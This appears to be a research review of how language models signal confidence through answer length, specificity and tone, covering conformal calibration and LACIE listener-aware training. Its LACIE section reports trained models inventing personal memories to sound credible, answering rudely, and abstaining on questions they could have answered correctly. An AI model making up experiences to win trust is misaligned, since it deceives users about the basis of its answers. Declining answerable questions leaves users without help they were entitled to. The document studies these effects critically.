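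Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that explanation. Across eight open-weight models, length was as informative without reasoning as with it on open-ended mathematics, but much less informative on multiple choice, where answers vary less in length. Length also transferred to other benchmarks worse than any other signal in the study. Hedging words seem to predict errors mainly because longer outputs contain more of them. The number of words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's output predicted errors with an AUC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47 after Althoubi controlled for length.

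In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) put 169 radiology questions to 34 models. The result for length and correctness was null, with the median response slightly longer when right (280 tokens) than when wrong (256). Their effect size converts to an AUC, so all these results can be compared on one scale.

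| Source | What the length is of | AUC of brevity as a sign of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o's replies on Qasper | 0.62 |
| Devic and colleagues | OpenThinker2's reasoning traces | 0.73 |
| Althoubi | Whole output, open-ended mathematics | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| Althoubi | Whole output, multiple choice | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| Farajiamiri and colleagues | Responses to radiology questions | 0.48 |

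Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones even when the question is the same, so the pattern doesn't arise only because hard questions need more steps and cause more errors. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small reasoning models each answered 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems that a model got right only some of the time, its wrong responses were over 5,500 tokens longer on average. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found the same tendency in ten reasoning models. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the lengths overlapped too much to judge a single answer by length alone. An exception is a causal-inference task in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), on which most models did modestly better when their traces were longer.

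Length can itself produce errors, so doubt is probably not the only reason longer answers tend to be less accurate. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found in controlled experiments that longer responses had a lower share of true claims, mainly because the models ran out of reliable knowledge. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that longer replies were associated with worse performance on five of six tasks. It suggests that longer replies contain more assumptions, which cause confusion in later turns.

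Most of the strong results concern reasoning, which chatbots usually keep separate from the answer. The length of the visible answer depends heavily on habit. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, and measured the excess length. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added its diameter and comparisons with other planets, though none of them can have been in doubt about the answer. When the input had almost no content, such as a row of smileys, GPT-5.2 typically wrote 190 characters more than a brief request for clarification would need. The researchers attribute the excess to a trained habit of offering help rather than to missing knowledge. In everyday chat, then, answer length may be mostly unrelated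 to confidence, with some tendency to run the wrong way.

### What detail does to readers

Even random variation in length misleads readers who take a long, detailed answer as a sign of knowledge. The experiment by Wu and colleagues gives an idea of how strong this effect is. It varied the detail and confidence of AI answers, and each of its 304 participants rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. Low-detail answers gave one source, one fact and at most one statistic, while high-detail answers gave at least two of each. Medium-confidence answers used the model's default style, with neither hedges nor assertive words.

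Among hedged answers, high detail moved beliefs 3.7 points further toward the AI's position than low detail did, and multiplied the odds that a participant changed sides by about 2.4. Among low-detail answers, removing the hedges moved beliefs 5.8 points further and multiplied those odds by about 2.1. Assertive wording moved beliefs only 3.4 points further than hedged wording and did not reliably make people change sides. So adding detail to hedged answers moved beliefs about two thirds as far as removing the hedges did, but raised the odds of changing sides slightly more.

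The AI was always right about the factual claims, so being persuaded raised people's accuracy from 63% to 80%. The experiment can't show how many would have followed a detailed wrong answer. It also didn't hold length constant while adding facts, so it can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of length.

Readers don't seem to treat a short answer as a warning. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues that used deliberately misleading questions, people who saw only a bare answer accepted most of the wrong ones, and they spent less time on questions the model got wrong (0.89 minutes) than on those it got right (1.05 minutes).

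### Could length be a deliberate signal?

A length-matched policy would make answers longer when internal confidence is high and shorter when it is low. The system would have to measure its confidence before writing the visible answer, for example by sampling several replies, because the length a model chooses unprompted tends to go the other way. It could still reason for as long as it needed to out of sight. The simplest version sets the length of the answer to question *q* at confidence *p* as

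$$L(q,p) = B(q) + g(p)$$

where *B* is the length of the shortest sufficient answer (the baseline that Borisov and colleagues use) and *g* is optional text that grows with confidence.

The main objection is that *B* varies far more between questions than *g* can. If *g* is 50 words when the model is sure and zero when it is not, a sure answer about the largest planet has 51 words, while a doubtful answer to a tax question that needs 150 words has 150. A reader who goes by length will trust the tax answer more. Readers can judge confidence from length only if they know how long an answer to that question should be, and people who ask about unfamiliar subjects usually don't. Trace length has the same problem. In the tests by Devic and colleagues, even correct traces grew longer as the questions got harder. The policy also adds 50 unnecessary words to the one-word answer about Jupiter.

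Another objection is that a short answer leaves a doubtful reader less to check. A small experiment by Friedman and colleagues gives this some support. Participants caught more of the planted errors in medium analyses than in short ones, though the uncertainty is large (the 95% intervals for the share caught run from 13% to 42% for short analyses and from 36% to 71% for medium ones). More text doesn't always improve checking. Participants did little better with long analyses than with short ones, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people agree with wrong answers slightly more often. Still, readers can't follow a derivation or look up a source that the model leaves out, and this policy would leave them out of the answers most likely to be wrong.

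A better version would have the model drop optional facts it is unsure of, while keeping the steps and sources needed to check its main answer. Doubtful answers would then usually be shorter than they are now, and the findings of Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger share of the remaining claims would be true. The model would need a confidence estimate for each claim rather than one for the whole answer. This approach is close to making claims less specific, and it doesn't depend on readers taking brevity as a sign of doubt. In the GPT-4o example, making all replies equally long would raise the AUC of a reader who trusts longer replies more from 0.38 to 0.5 by removing the misleading cue.

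*Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes the nearest existing method, which uses a model's uncertainty to help decide when to stop writing, but its aim is to save computation. The method cut the text generated by three small open models by 48%, though the evaluation of quality was mostly automatic. The paper warns that an answer can end in a complete sentence and still lack information the user asked for.

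No user study seems to have matched length alone to a model's internal confidence. A fair test would keep the main answer and the tone fixed and mix easy questions with hard ones. One group would read answers whose length followed the model's confidence, a second would read the same answers with the lengths shuffled, and a third would read answers cut to the shortest length that still answered the question. If the first group could not tell right answers from wrong ones better than the third, there would be no reason to use length as a signal, although cutting padding could still be worthwhile.

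## Giving a less specific answer when unsure

A model that doubts a detail can leave it out and assert something broader, such as a decade instead of a year. Readers can then infer the model's confidence only from how specific the answer is, which is an implicit cue. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, developed a procedure for this with a statistical guarantee. It is among the closest tested methods to purely implicit matching, although they tested the accuracy of the answers and did not test the method on readers.

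### Partial knowledge inside wrong answers

The idea goes back to Yona, Aharoni and Geva's *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024). They asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils was born, and got "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. A grader who expects a full date gives the model no credit for the correct year, and a reader who sees only one of the dates has no reason to trust the year more than the day.

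To measure such partial knowledge, they built a set of 12,452 questions, each with correct answers ordered from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, these are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any of the listed answers, and a separate informativeness score shrinks by a constant factor with each step towards the least specific one.

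Their method samples several replies and asks a model what they have in common. With the medium-sized version of PaLM 2, this cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to roughly 36%. Prompting the model to say "I don't know" when unsure cut errors about as much, but it left 20% of the questions unanswered, compared with 7% for the sampling method. The difference came from less specific but correct answers, which rose from 5% to 20%.

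Some of that gain comes simply from coarse answers being easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could answer "Russia" just because a name sounds Russian. The method also lacks a direct way for a developer to choose how often the final answers should be right, which conformal prediction adds.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns single guesses into sets of possible answers that contain the right one at least as often as the user chooses. Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's temperature, and we have the errors of 99 past forecasts. We sort the errors by size, take the 90th smallest, and report tomorrow's forecast plus or minus that amount. If tomorrow is like the past days, the new forecast's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the one we chose.

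The past forecasts are the calibration data. In general, for a tolerated error rate α, the method builds a set *C(X)* for each new case *X* so that the true answer *Y* satisfies

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The forecaster doesn't have to be accurate, because large past errors produce wide ranges. But the new case must come from the same source as the calibration data. The 90% is also an average over cases, so the ranges could be right on 99% of calm days and a much smaller share of stormy ones.

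For a language model, the set would be a list of candidate answers, which makes an awkward reply. Jiang and colleagues replace the list with a single claim that is true of every answer on it.

### From sampled answers to a broader claim

The system asks Llama 3 8B the same question 100 times, and GPT-4o groups the replies by meaning. Starting with the most frequent answer, GPT-4o adds other answers in order of similarity to those already chosen, producing a series of growing sets. If Llama mostly dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2019 or 2016, GPT-4o adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. Adding answers by frequency would give sets that are hard to describe in one phrase.

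For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that fits the answers inside it and excludes those outside. The prompt presents the set as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken, because GPT-4o otherwise tended to ignore answers it could identify as false. One of the researchers checked about fifty claims by hand and found a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91.

The system picks the smallest set that contains at least λ of the 100 replies, where λ is a threshold, and shows the reader the corresponding claim. This ties the claim's specificity to the model's internal confidence, measured by agreement among the replies. With a threshold of 60, the system keeps the original answer if 85 replies agree, but broadens it if only 40 do.

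Because GPT-4o writes each claim freely, a broader set doesn't always produce a claim that is more likely to be true, and ordinary conformal prediction relies on that. Jiang and colleagues therefore use an extension called Learn-Then-Test. For each threshold, it assumes that the true error rate is above the tolerated rate ε, then calculates how surprising the results on the calibration questions would be if that were so. Thresholds with sufficiently surprising results pass. The guarantee is

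$$P\bigl(R(\lambda) \le \varepsilon\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

where *R(λ)* is the error rate on new questions and δ is the accepted risk that the calibration questions were unrepresentative by bad luck.

This example uses invented numbers for a question about the year a bridge opened. Of 100 replies, 40 name 1934, 35 name other years in the 1930s, 20 name years in the 1920s or 1940s, and 5 name years in the 1890s. The example has only three levels, but the real system would also form sets in between. The last column shows how many of 1,000 calibration questions the system gets right at each threshold.

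| Threshold λ | Answer about the bridge | Replies covered | Calibration questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | It opened in 1934 | 40 | 400 |
| 60 | It opened in the 1930s | 75 | 600 |
| 90 | It opened between 1920 and 1949 | 95 | 750 |

Suppose the developer tolerates 45% errors. At a threshold of 60, the system makes 400 errors. If its true error rate were 45%, it would make so few errors only about once in a thousand tries, so the threshold passes. The threshold of 30 fails, with 600 errors, and the threshold of 90 passes but makes answers less specific than necessary. The developer therefore picks 60, and the system answers that the bridge opened in the 1930s. If the bridge opened in 1936, this answer is right even though the exact one would have been wrong. A developer who tolerated only 30% errors would have to use 90.

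The guarantee covers the error rate over many questions from the same source, not the individual answer about this bridge. A threshold set on trivia questions doesn't guarantee the error rate on medical questions. If the model repeats the same wrong answer in all 100 replies, the threshold won't make the system give a less specific one.

The language model that graded the answers was instructed to accept any claim consistent with the reference answer, however general. The instructions list "Something" as acceptable when the reference is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" as acceptable for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. An uninformative answer would therefore satisfy the guarantee, so the accuracy figures mean little without a measure of how informative the answers remain.

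### Factuality and specificity in the tests

Jiang and colleagues measured specificity by how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only the question:

$$\text{informativeness} = -\log P(\text{claim} \mid \text{question})$$

A separate model estimates the probability, with people's names masked so that it can't use memorized facts about them. If it gave a particular year a probability of 0.01 and the decade 0.1, the scores would be 4.6 and 2.3.

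The researchers tested the system on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and on Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches. On both, accuracy rose and informativeness fell steadily as the threshold increased. Accuracy on the test questions stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, which suggests that the system was not just making empty claims. When they instead prompted Llama to make its answers less specific until it was confident enough, the answers quickly lost most of their content.

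On SimpleQA, Jiang and colleagues report that the small Llama model overtook GPT-4o, which scores 38.2%, by answering less specifically. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4o was giving exact answers. The accuracy charts span roughly 10% to 50% on SimpleQA and 30% to 70% on Natural Questions, so even the broadest answers were often wrong. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the system answered Kiev, then a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, and finally a major cultural centre of Ukraine, which was the only correct answer.

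The system also beat abstention by a wide margin on SimpleQA. The comparison matched the share of questions that the abstaining system declined with the average share of sampled replies that the other system's claims covered. But declining to answer and answering less specifically are different losses, and a user might prefer 40 exact answers and 60 refusals to 100 vague answers.

The method makes a claim less specific until it is likely enough to be true to justify an assured tone, rather than keeping the specific claim and expressing less confidence in it. If every answer ended up 95% likely to be true, readers could trust them all equally. At the accuracy reached on SimpleQA, though, the less specific answers would still need a hedge to avoid sounding overconfident.

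### Models that choose the level themselves

Drawing 100 replies and processing them with GPT-4o is expensive, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 3,770 of the resulting rewrites. The fine-tuned model takes a claim and a required level of confidence, from "would guess" upwards, and rewrites the claim in one step. On biographies, it raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported and followed the requested levels better than the original Llama.

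The published rewrites show how the method fails. At the "confident" level, the claim that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals became a claim that he played a positive number of them. A claim that one poet used a rhyming device became a statement that the device is traditional in Urdu poetry, which is no longer about the poet. The director Tadashi Imai's death date changed from 1999 to "sometime between the 1960s and 2000", and then to a statement that the date is uncertain. The last version hedges explicitly, so even this method doesn't always convey uncertainty implicitly.

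The rewriter still needs someone to choose the level of detail. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four newer models to choose it on their own. For questions about dates and places in the lives of famous people, they sampled 20 replies per question and trained the model to give the most specific answer that at least 16 of the replies shared, or to say "I don't know" if there was none. After training, the model needs to generate only one reply per question.

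To score dates, they gave a wrong answer −1, no answer 0, and a right answer a value that depends on *w*, the width in years of the period it names:

$$G = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(365{,}000)}$$

A correct answer scores 1 for the exact day, 0.54 for the year, 0.36 for the decade and 0.18 for the century, and a wrong answer loses 1 point. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of getting the day right, 85% for the year and 95% for the decade. The expected scores are −0.20, 0.31 and 0.29, so it should give the year. If the penalty for errors doubles, the decade becomes the best choice. The right level of detail therefore depends on the stakes as well as on internal confidence.

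The table gives their results for dates, with scores multiplied by 100. The fixed level is the single level that scored best for each model in hindsight, a century for LFM2.5 and a year for the others.

| Model | Accuracy: original / fixed level / trained | Score: original / fixed level / trained |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% / 87% / 56% | −74 / 3 / 3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% / 75% / 70% | −24 / 15 / 30 |
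| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% / 84% / 70% | 20 / 29 / 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% / 83% / 63% | −3 / 30 / 16 |

Reducing Ministral's dates to just the year nearly doubled its accuracy, because many of its wrong dates had the right year. Training clearly did better than the fixed level of detail for Ministral and Qwen, but not for Gemma, the largest of the four models. On other kinds of questions, training also led Gemma to give wrong answers where it had previously declined to answer.

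The trained models broadened their answers more often when the original model's token probabilities were low, which is the more important result for matching style to confidence. This held for all four models on three further sets of questions. The odds of a broader answer were between 1.3 and 11 times as high in the least confident quarter as in the most confident quarter, so a broader answer is a cue to lower confidence, but the strength of that cue varies a great deal.

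Models can also trade detail for accuracy within longer answers. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split a response into single claims, ask the model how confident it is in each, and replace the doubtful ones with broader versions. A broader version would have corrected a mistake by Google's chatbot Bard, which wrongly said in 2023 that the James Webb telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Removing "the very first" would have made the sentence true. Across five models, broadening doubtful claims gave a better balance of accuracy and retained information than deleting them.

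### What readers can take from a broad answer

A hedge only works if the reader notices it and interprets it correctly. A less specific answer protects even inattentive readers, because it leaves out the doubtful detail that could mislead them or make the answer more persuasive. It also shows which part of the answer is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh note that "probably March 10, 1879" leaves open whether the day, the month or the year is uncertain, while "1879" does not.

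People may not read a broad answer as a sign of doubt. Someone who asks for a year and gets a decade will notice that the answer is incomplete, but someone who asks where a singer was born and hears "Ukraine" may think that is the whole answer, since people often name just the country even when they know the town. As with answer length, readers need to know what a full answer would look like to notice the doubt.

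No study seems to have shown people answers broadened in this way and measured their confidence. Jiang and colleagues used no human participants and left the effect on people's decisions to future work. Ellinger and Groh had two people compare the specificity of 200 pairs of answers, and the two people agreed only 68% of the time. Ordinary readers would find specificity harder to judge because they see only one answer.

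Readers should put more trust in precise answers from a system that is precise only when it is sure, but the closest evidence suggests they may not. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested a similar inference with refusals and found that participants did not see definite answers as more confident when the AI sometimes refused to answer. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) gave people forecasts of varying precision, which made no measurable difference to their confidence in their decisions. Neither experiment used broadened AI answers, so both are only weak evidence about this method.

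Some questions have no useful broader answer. The only less specific response to a yes-or-no question is a refusal, and Jiang and colleagues left such questions out of their tests. For a doctor deciding whether sotorasib suits a patient with the G12C mutation, "a mutant form of KRAS" is true but doesn't help. Broad answers can also make a poor system seem trustworthy "through vagueness alone", as *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns. The scoring rules used in this research don't fully prevent that. When Ellinger and Groh ranked any correct answer above any wrong one, generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, trained or not.

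## Training a model against a simulated listener: LACIE

A less specific answer conveys doubt only if readers take it that way, and the methods that produce such answers don't involve a reader. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), short for Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence, adds a simulated reader to training. One language model, the speaker, answers questions, and another, the listener, accepts or rejects each answer according to how confident it sounds. The speaker then trains on comparisons that favour right answers the listener accepts and wrong answers it rejects. The evidence for LACIE covers implicit cues and explicit hedges together.

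### Building the training pairs

Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. Its prompt asked for one or two sentences that reflected how confident it was and why it believed its answer was right. The researchers used another prompt to extract the short answer from each reply, and marked that answer right if it matched any phrasing TriviaQA accepts.

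The listener was also Mistral 7B. The researchers prompted it to act as if it knew nothing about the world and to accept answers that sounded confident. It still tended to accept answers that it would have given itself, so they replaced the answer in each reply with a placeholder. The listener's probability of accepting a reply simulates a reader's confidence in it. The researchers counted a reply as accepted if this probability was above 0.66, the median in the training data.

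They then ranked the four possible outcomes:

$$(\text{right, accepted}) = (\text{wrong, rejected}) > (\text{right, rejected}) > (\text{wrong, accepted})$$

Convincing the listener of a wrong answer is the worst outcome, worse than failing to convince it of a right one. The example below uses a question from the paper, "Who was the first Prime Minister of Australia?" (the right answer is Edmund Barton), with invented listener probabilities.

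| Reply | Correct? | Listener's probability | Outcome | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. I'm very sure it was Edmund Barton. | Yes | 0.85 | Accepted | Joint first |
| B. It was Alfred Deakin. I know because I read his biography. | No | 0.80 | Accepted | Last |
| C. Edmund Barton. Confidence: 25%. | Yes | 0.30 | Rejected | Third |
| D. Perhaps Alfred Deakin, but I'm guessing. | No | 0.15 | Rejected | Joint first |

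A and D rank equally, so they don't form a pair. The other combinations give five pairs: A over B, A over C, C over B, D over B and D over C. The real training data has the same five types of pair, with 2,757 of each and 13,785 in total.

The ranking places D above C, even though D gives a wrong name and C gives the right one, because it puts whether the listener judged a reply correctly ahead of whether the reply was right. The listener was correct to reject D and mistaken to reject C. A fifth of the pairs are of this type. Two fifths favour a right answer over a wrong one, and the other two fifths compare replies that are both right or both wrong and differ only in how sure they sound.

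The speaker learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that doesn't need a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid q)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid q)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse replies to question *q*, π is the probability that the model gives a reply, and $\pi_0$ is that probability before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

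This procedure trains the speaker on whether its answers are correct, without measuring its internal confidence. Most of its pairs reward sounding sure on the kinds of questions it usually gets right and sounding unsure on the kinds it usually gets wrong. The speaker can't check whether its answer to a new question is correct, so to apply what it learned, it has to rely on whatever internal signals separate the two cases. Its wording can therefore come to follow its internal confidence.

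### Results with the simulated listener

The researchers trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, and tested them on 1,000 other TriviaQA questions with the same Mistral listener. On average, LACIE raised the listener's AUC by 0.207 over the base models and lowered its ECE by 0.078. They also trained versions on pairs that favoured right answers over wrong ones, regardless of the listener's judgement. This raised the AUC by about 0.07, so roughly two thirds of LACIE's gain depends on the listener.

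| Model | Training | AUC | ECE | Given answers that were right | Accepted answers that were right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 59% | 56% | 1% |
| | Correctness | 0.58 | 0.16 | 61% | 63% | 9% |
| | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 60% | 69% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.57 | 0.19 | 56% | 55% | 13% |
| | Correctness | 0.63 | 0.24 | 64% | 63% | 10% |
| | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 61% | 70% | 35% |
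| Llama 3 70B | None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 66% | 58% | 13% |
| | Correctness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 78% | 78% | 12% |
| | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 69% | 84% | 33% |

The AUC figures may overstate the change in wording. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues exclude abstentions from the ECE but don't mention excluding them from the AUC. If each "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer that the listener rejects, a model can raise its AUC just by answering fewer questions.

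Comparing all the answers a model gave with those the listener accepted largely avoids this problem. If the listener accepted answers at random, the percentage correct would be the same for both. The two percentages were nearly equal after training on correctness, which made the models' answers more accurate but did little to help the listener choose among them. After LACIE training, the percentage correct was 9 to 15 points higher for accepted answers than for all answers given. The wording therefore helped the listener tell right answers from wrong ones, even among the questions the model chose to answer.

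The advantage is less clear for chat models. LACIE raised their AUC by 12.7 points on average, but for Llama 3 8B, training on correctness did almost as well (0.71 against 0.72). Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tried an existing prompt that asks for a numerical confidence, a purely explicit hedge. With Llama 3 70B, those numbers had an AUC of 0.69, against 0.70 for the chat model trained with LACIE. The prompt also gave a lower ECE (0.09 against 0.15) and never led the model to abstain. The researchers caution that the prompted scores cluster near 0% and 100%, which can make the ECE look good when a model is usually right.

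The same listener, Mistral 7B, helped create the training data and then scored the result, so the speaker may have learned what persuades that model in particular. With Llama 3 8B as the listener, the Mistral speaker's AUC still rose, but by 11 points instead of 20, so the measured gain depends substantially on the choice of listener.

### The test on people

Five people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged answers to 100 trivia questions. Each question came with one answer from the Mistral 7B base model and one from the LACIE version, and the researchers chose the questions so that the base model was right on half. They dropped answers to questions that the annotator already knew, which left 79 answers from the base model and 78 from the LACIE version.

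| Model | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 | 0.54 |
| LACIE | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 | 0.70 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. The last column converts the counts to AUC with the formula for yes-or-no judgements. An AUC of 0.70 is close to the 0.65 to 0.69 that readers reached with matched hedges in the Irvine experiments, although those readers gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgements.

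The sample is small. The share of wrong answers accepted fell from 76% to 41%, a drop of 35 points (rough 95% interval: 15 to 55). The interval doesn't account for differences between annotators, and with only five of them, one unusually trusting person could change the result considerably.

The researchers don't report whether the answers included abstentions. If a quarter of the trained model's 78 answers were abstentions, as in the automatic test, they could account for about 20 of the 24 rejections. The result would then be due more to abstention than to style. There were probably fewer abstentions than that, because both models gave 37 right answers in this sample, whereas on the full test LACIE reduced Mistral's accuracy from 55% to 45%.

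The instructions also encouraged caution. Annotators scored 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost 1 for accepting a wrong answer, and lost 0.5 for rejecting a right one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, accepting it earns 2*p* − 1 on average and rejecting it earns 1 − 1.5*p*, so accepting is better only when *p* is above 57%. However, the instructions gave 50% as the cut-off, and the score did not affect pay. To qualify, people had to judge four practice answers, two confident and two clearly unsure, as the researchers expected. This probably selected people who pay attention to how sure an answer sounds.

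### More detail, more hedges and invented memories

To see what training had changed, the researchers labelled the confidence cues in 100 examples without knowing which model had written each reply. The implicit cues had moved in the intended direction. The trained model gave slightly more detail than the original when it was right and less when it was wrong, and its tone was sometimes more authoritative on right answers. It also used more explicit cues, hedging more on wrong answers and stating its confidence more often, while the original rarely hedged.

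When asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from the song "Gangsta's Paradise", the original model named the wrong film without hedging. The trained model also got it wrong, but it guessed a Batman film and added that it was "not too sure", which would be enough to make most readers doubt the answer.

The experiment can't show how much the implicit cues contributed on their own. The speaker was prompted to express its confidence in both training and testing. The listener's prompt included two examples, one beginning "I'm 100% sure" and one describing the answer as a random guess, which directed the listener towards explicit statements. A simple follow-up would be to remove every explicit hedge from the trained model's replies and ask people to judge what remained. If they still accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, detail and tone would be helping them tell the two apart.

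Some of the implicit cues were false, since the models often supported an answer with an invented personal history, such as having seen a film "on the big screen" or having read about Pearl Harbor at school. These stories suggest a reason for knowing the answer, so a reader who believes them will trust the answer more. The human test may have made the stories more believable because it presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that human-like language can lead users to think a chatbot is more competent.

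LACIE does little to prevent such inventions. Its ranking depends only on whether the final answer is right and whether the listener accepts it. A reply that uses a false memory to get a right answer accepted therefore ranks at the top, and training can reinforce the invention. If the same memory gets a wrong answer accepted, the reply ranks last. At best, training would make invented memories a more reliable sign of a right answer, but they would still be untrue. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found them both before and after training, and suggest that the preference data could also penalise them.

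### Abstention, lost answers and tone

The largest drawback is that the trained models answer fewer questions. Abstention rose from under 1% to 25% for Mistral 7B, and from about 13% to around a third for the two Llama base models. The researchers had not trained the models to abstain, since every reply in the training data contained an answer. The Llama chat models abstained much less after LACIE training, on 8% and 5% of questions.

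The trained Mistral model tended to decline questions that the original model had got wrong. The original had been right on 33% of the declined questions, compared with 62% of the others. In a separate check, the researchers drew 40 answers from the original model for each of 200 questions, half of which the trained model had declined. The original gave more distinct answers to the declined questions, a sign of low internal confidence. This result is the most direct evidence that LACIE makes a model's behaviour follow its internal confidence, though it concerns abstention rather than wording.

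Even so, a third of Mistral's abstentions replaced an answer that would have been right. Asked for a number-one single from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, the original model correctly named "Upside Down", but the trained one replied that it was not familiar with her work. On the 1,000 test questions, the simulated listener accepted about 141 fewer wrong answers from the trained Mistral model, but also 117 fewer right ones. The human test did not show a similar loss of right answers.

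Results were similar on TruthfulQA, a benchmark outside the training data whose questions invite common misconceptions. Mistral's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.39 with training on correctness and to 0.55 with LACIE. LACIE also lowered informativeness from 0.99 to 0.90. Replies such as "I don't know" generally score zero on informativeness but aren't false. They could explain roughly 9 of the 28 points gained in truthfulness, so most of the gain must have another source.

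The last drawback is that the trained model can be rude. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December, gave its confidence as 100%, and explained: "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Its confident replies often stressed how easy the question was. The listener judged only how sure a reply sounded, so training did not penalize rudeness. The researchers acknowledge that users may find this off-putting, and leave training for both calibration and politeness to future work.

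### Later tests and newer models

No published work seems to have repeated the human test or applied LACIE to a current frontier model. The only retest found is in *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu et al., 2025), which trained LACIE versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on five sets of questions. The average AUC rose by 3 to 6 points over the original models, and the ECE fell by 4 to 7 points. Two of the three LACIE versions did worse than the originals when they had to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. These tests scored the models' stated confidence, not a listener's impression, so they show how far the training carries over to explicit hedges but not whether it achieves its own aim.

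ConfTuner trains a model to state accurate percentages without a simulated listener. Its loss is the Brier score averaged over the percentages the model might state, weighted by how likely the model is to state each one. ConfTuner beat LACIE on average AUC and ECE for all three models, and needed 2,000 generated replies, while LACIE used 100,000.

Li and colleagues then prompted their Llama model to express its uncertainty in words, with phrases such as "I'm fairly certain", and asked GPT-4o to estimate the confidence those words implied. They call such phrases implicit because they contain no number, but these are explicit hedges. GPT-4o's estimates had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the original model's wording. This suggests that a model can learn to convey confidence to a simulated reader without training against one. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also trains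 on stated confidence without a listener, and reports fewer overconfident errors with no loss of reasoning accuracy.

Newer models still have the problem that LACIE tries to solve. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) measured the average internal confidence behind each hedge that 13 models used. They then compared a hedge's average on one set of questions with the model's confidence in other sentences containing that hedge. For GPT-5, the difference was 0.11 within the same set and 0.26 on other sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 0.08 and 0.12. A hedge that a model learns to use well on trivia may therefore reflect a different level of confidence on other subjects.

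*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested open models as simulated listeners by comparing them with people who had decided whether to rely on a partly hidden AI answer or look it up. People relied on 90.1% of strongly worded answers about college mathematics, while a chat version of Mistral 7B relied on 9.9%. Even the best model in the main comparison differed from people by an average of 22.5 points.

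Errors of that size don't necessarily undermine LACIE, because it sets the threshold at the listener's own median. A listener that is far too sceptical can still produce useful pairs if it ranks replies as people would. Mistral's ranking of the 15 conditions correlated with people's at 0.61, and a 72-billion-parameter model's at 0.87. A larger listener might therefore give better training data. The ECE results are harder to carry over to people, since ECE depends on the listener's actual probabilities.

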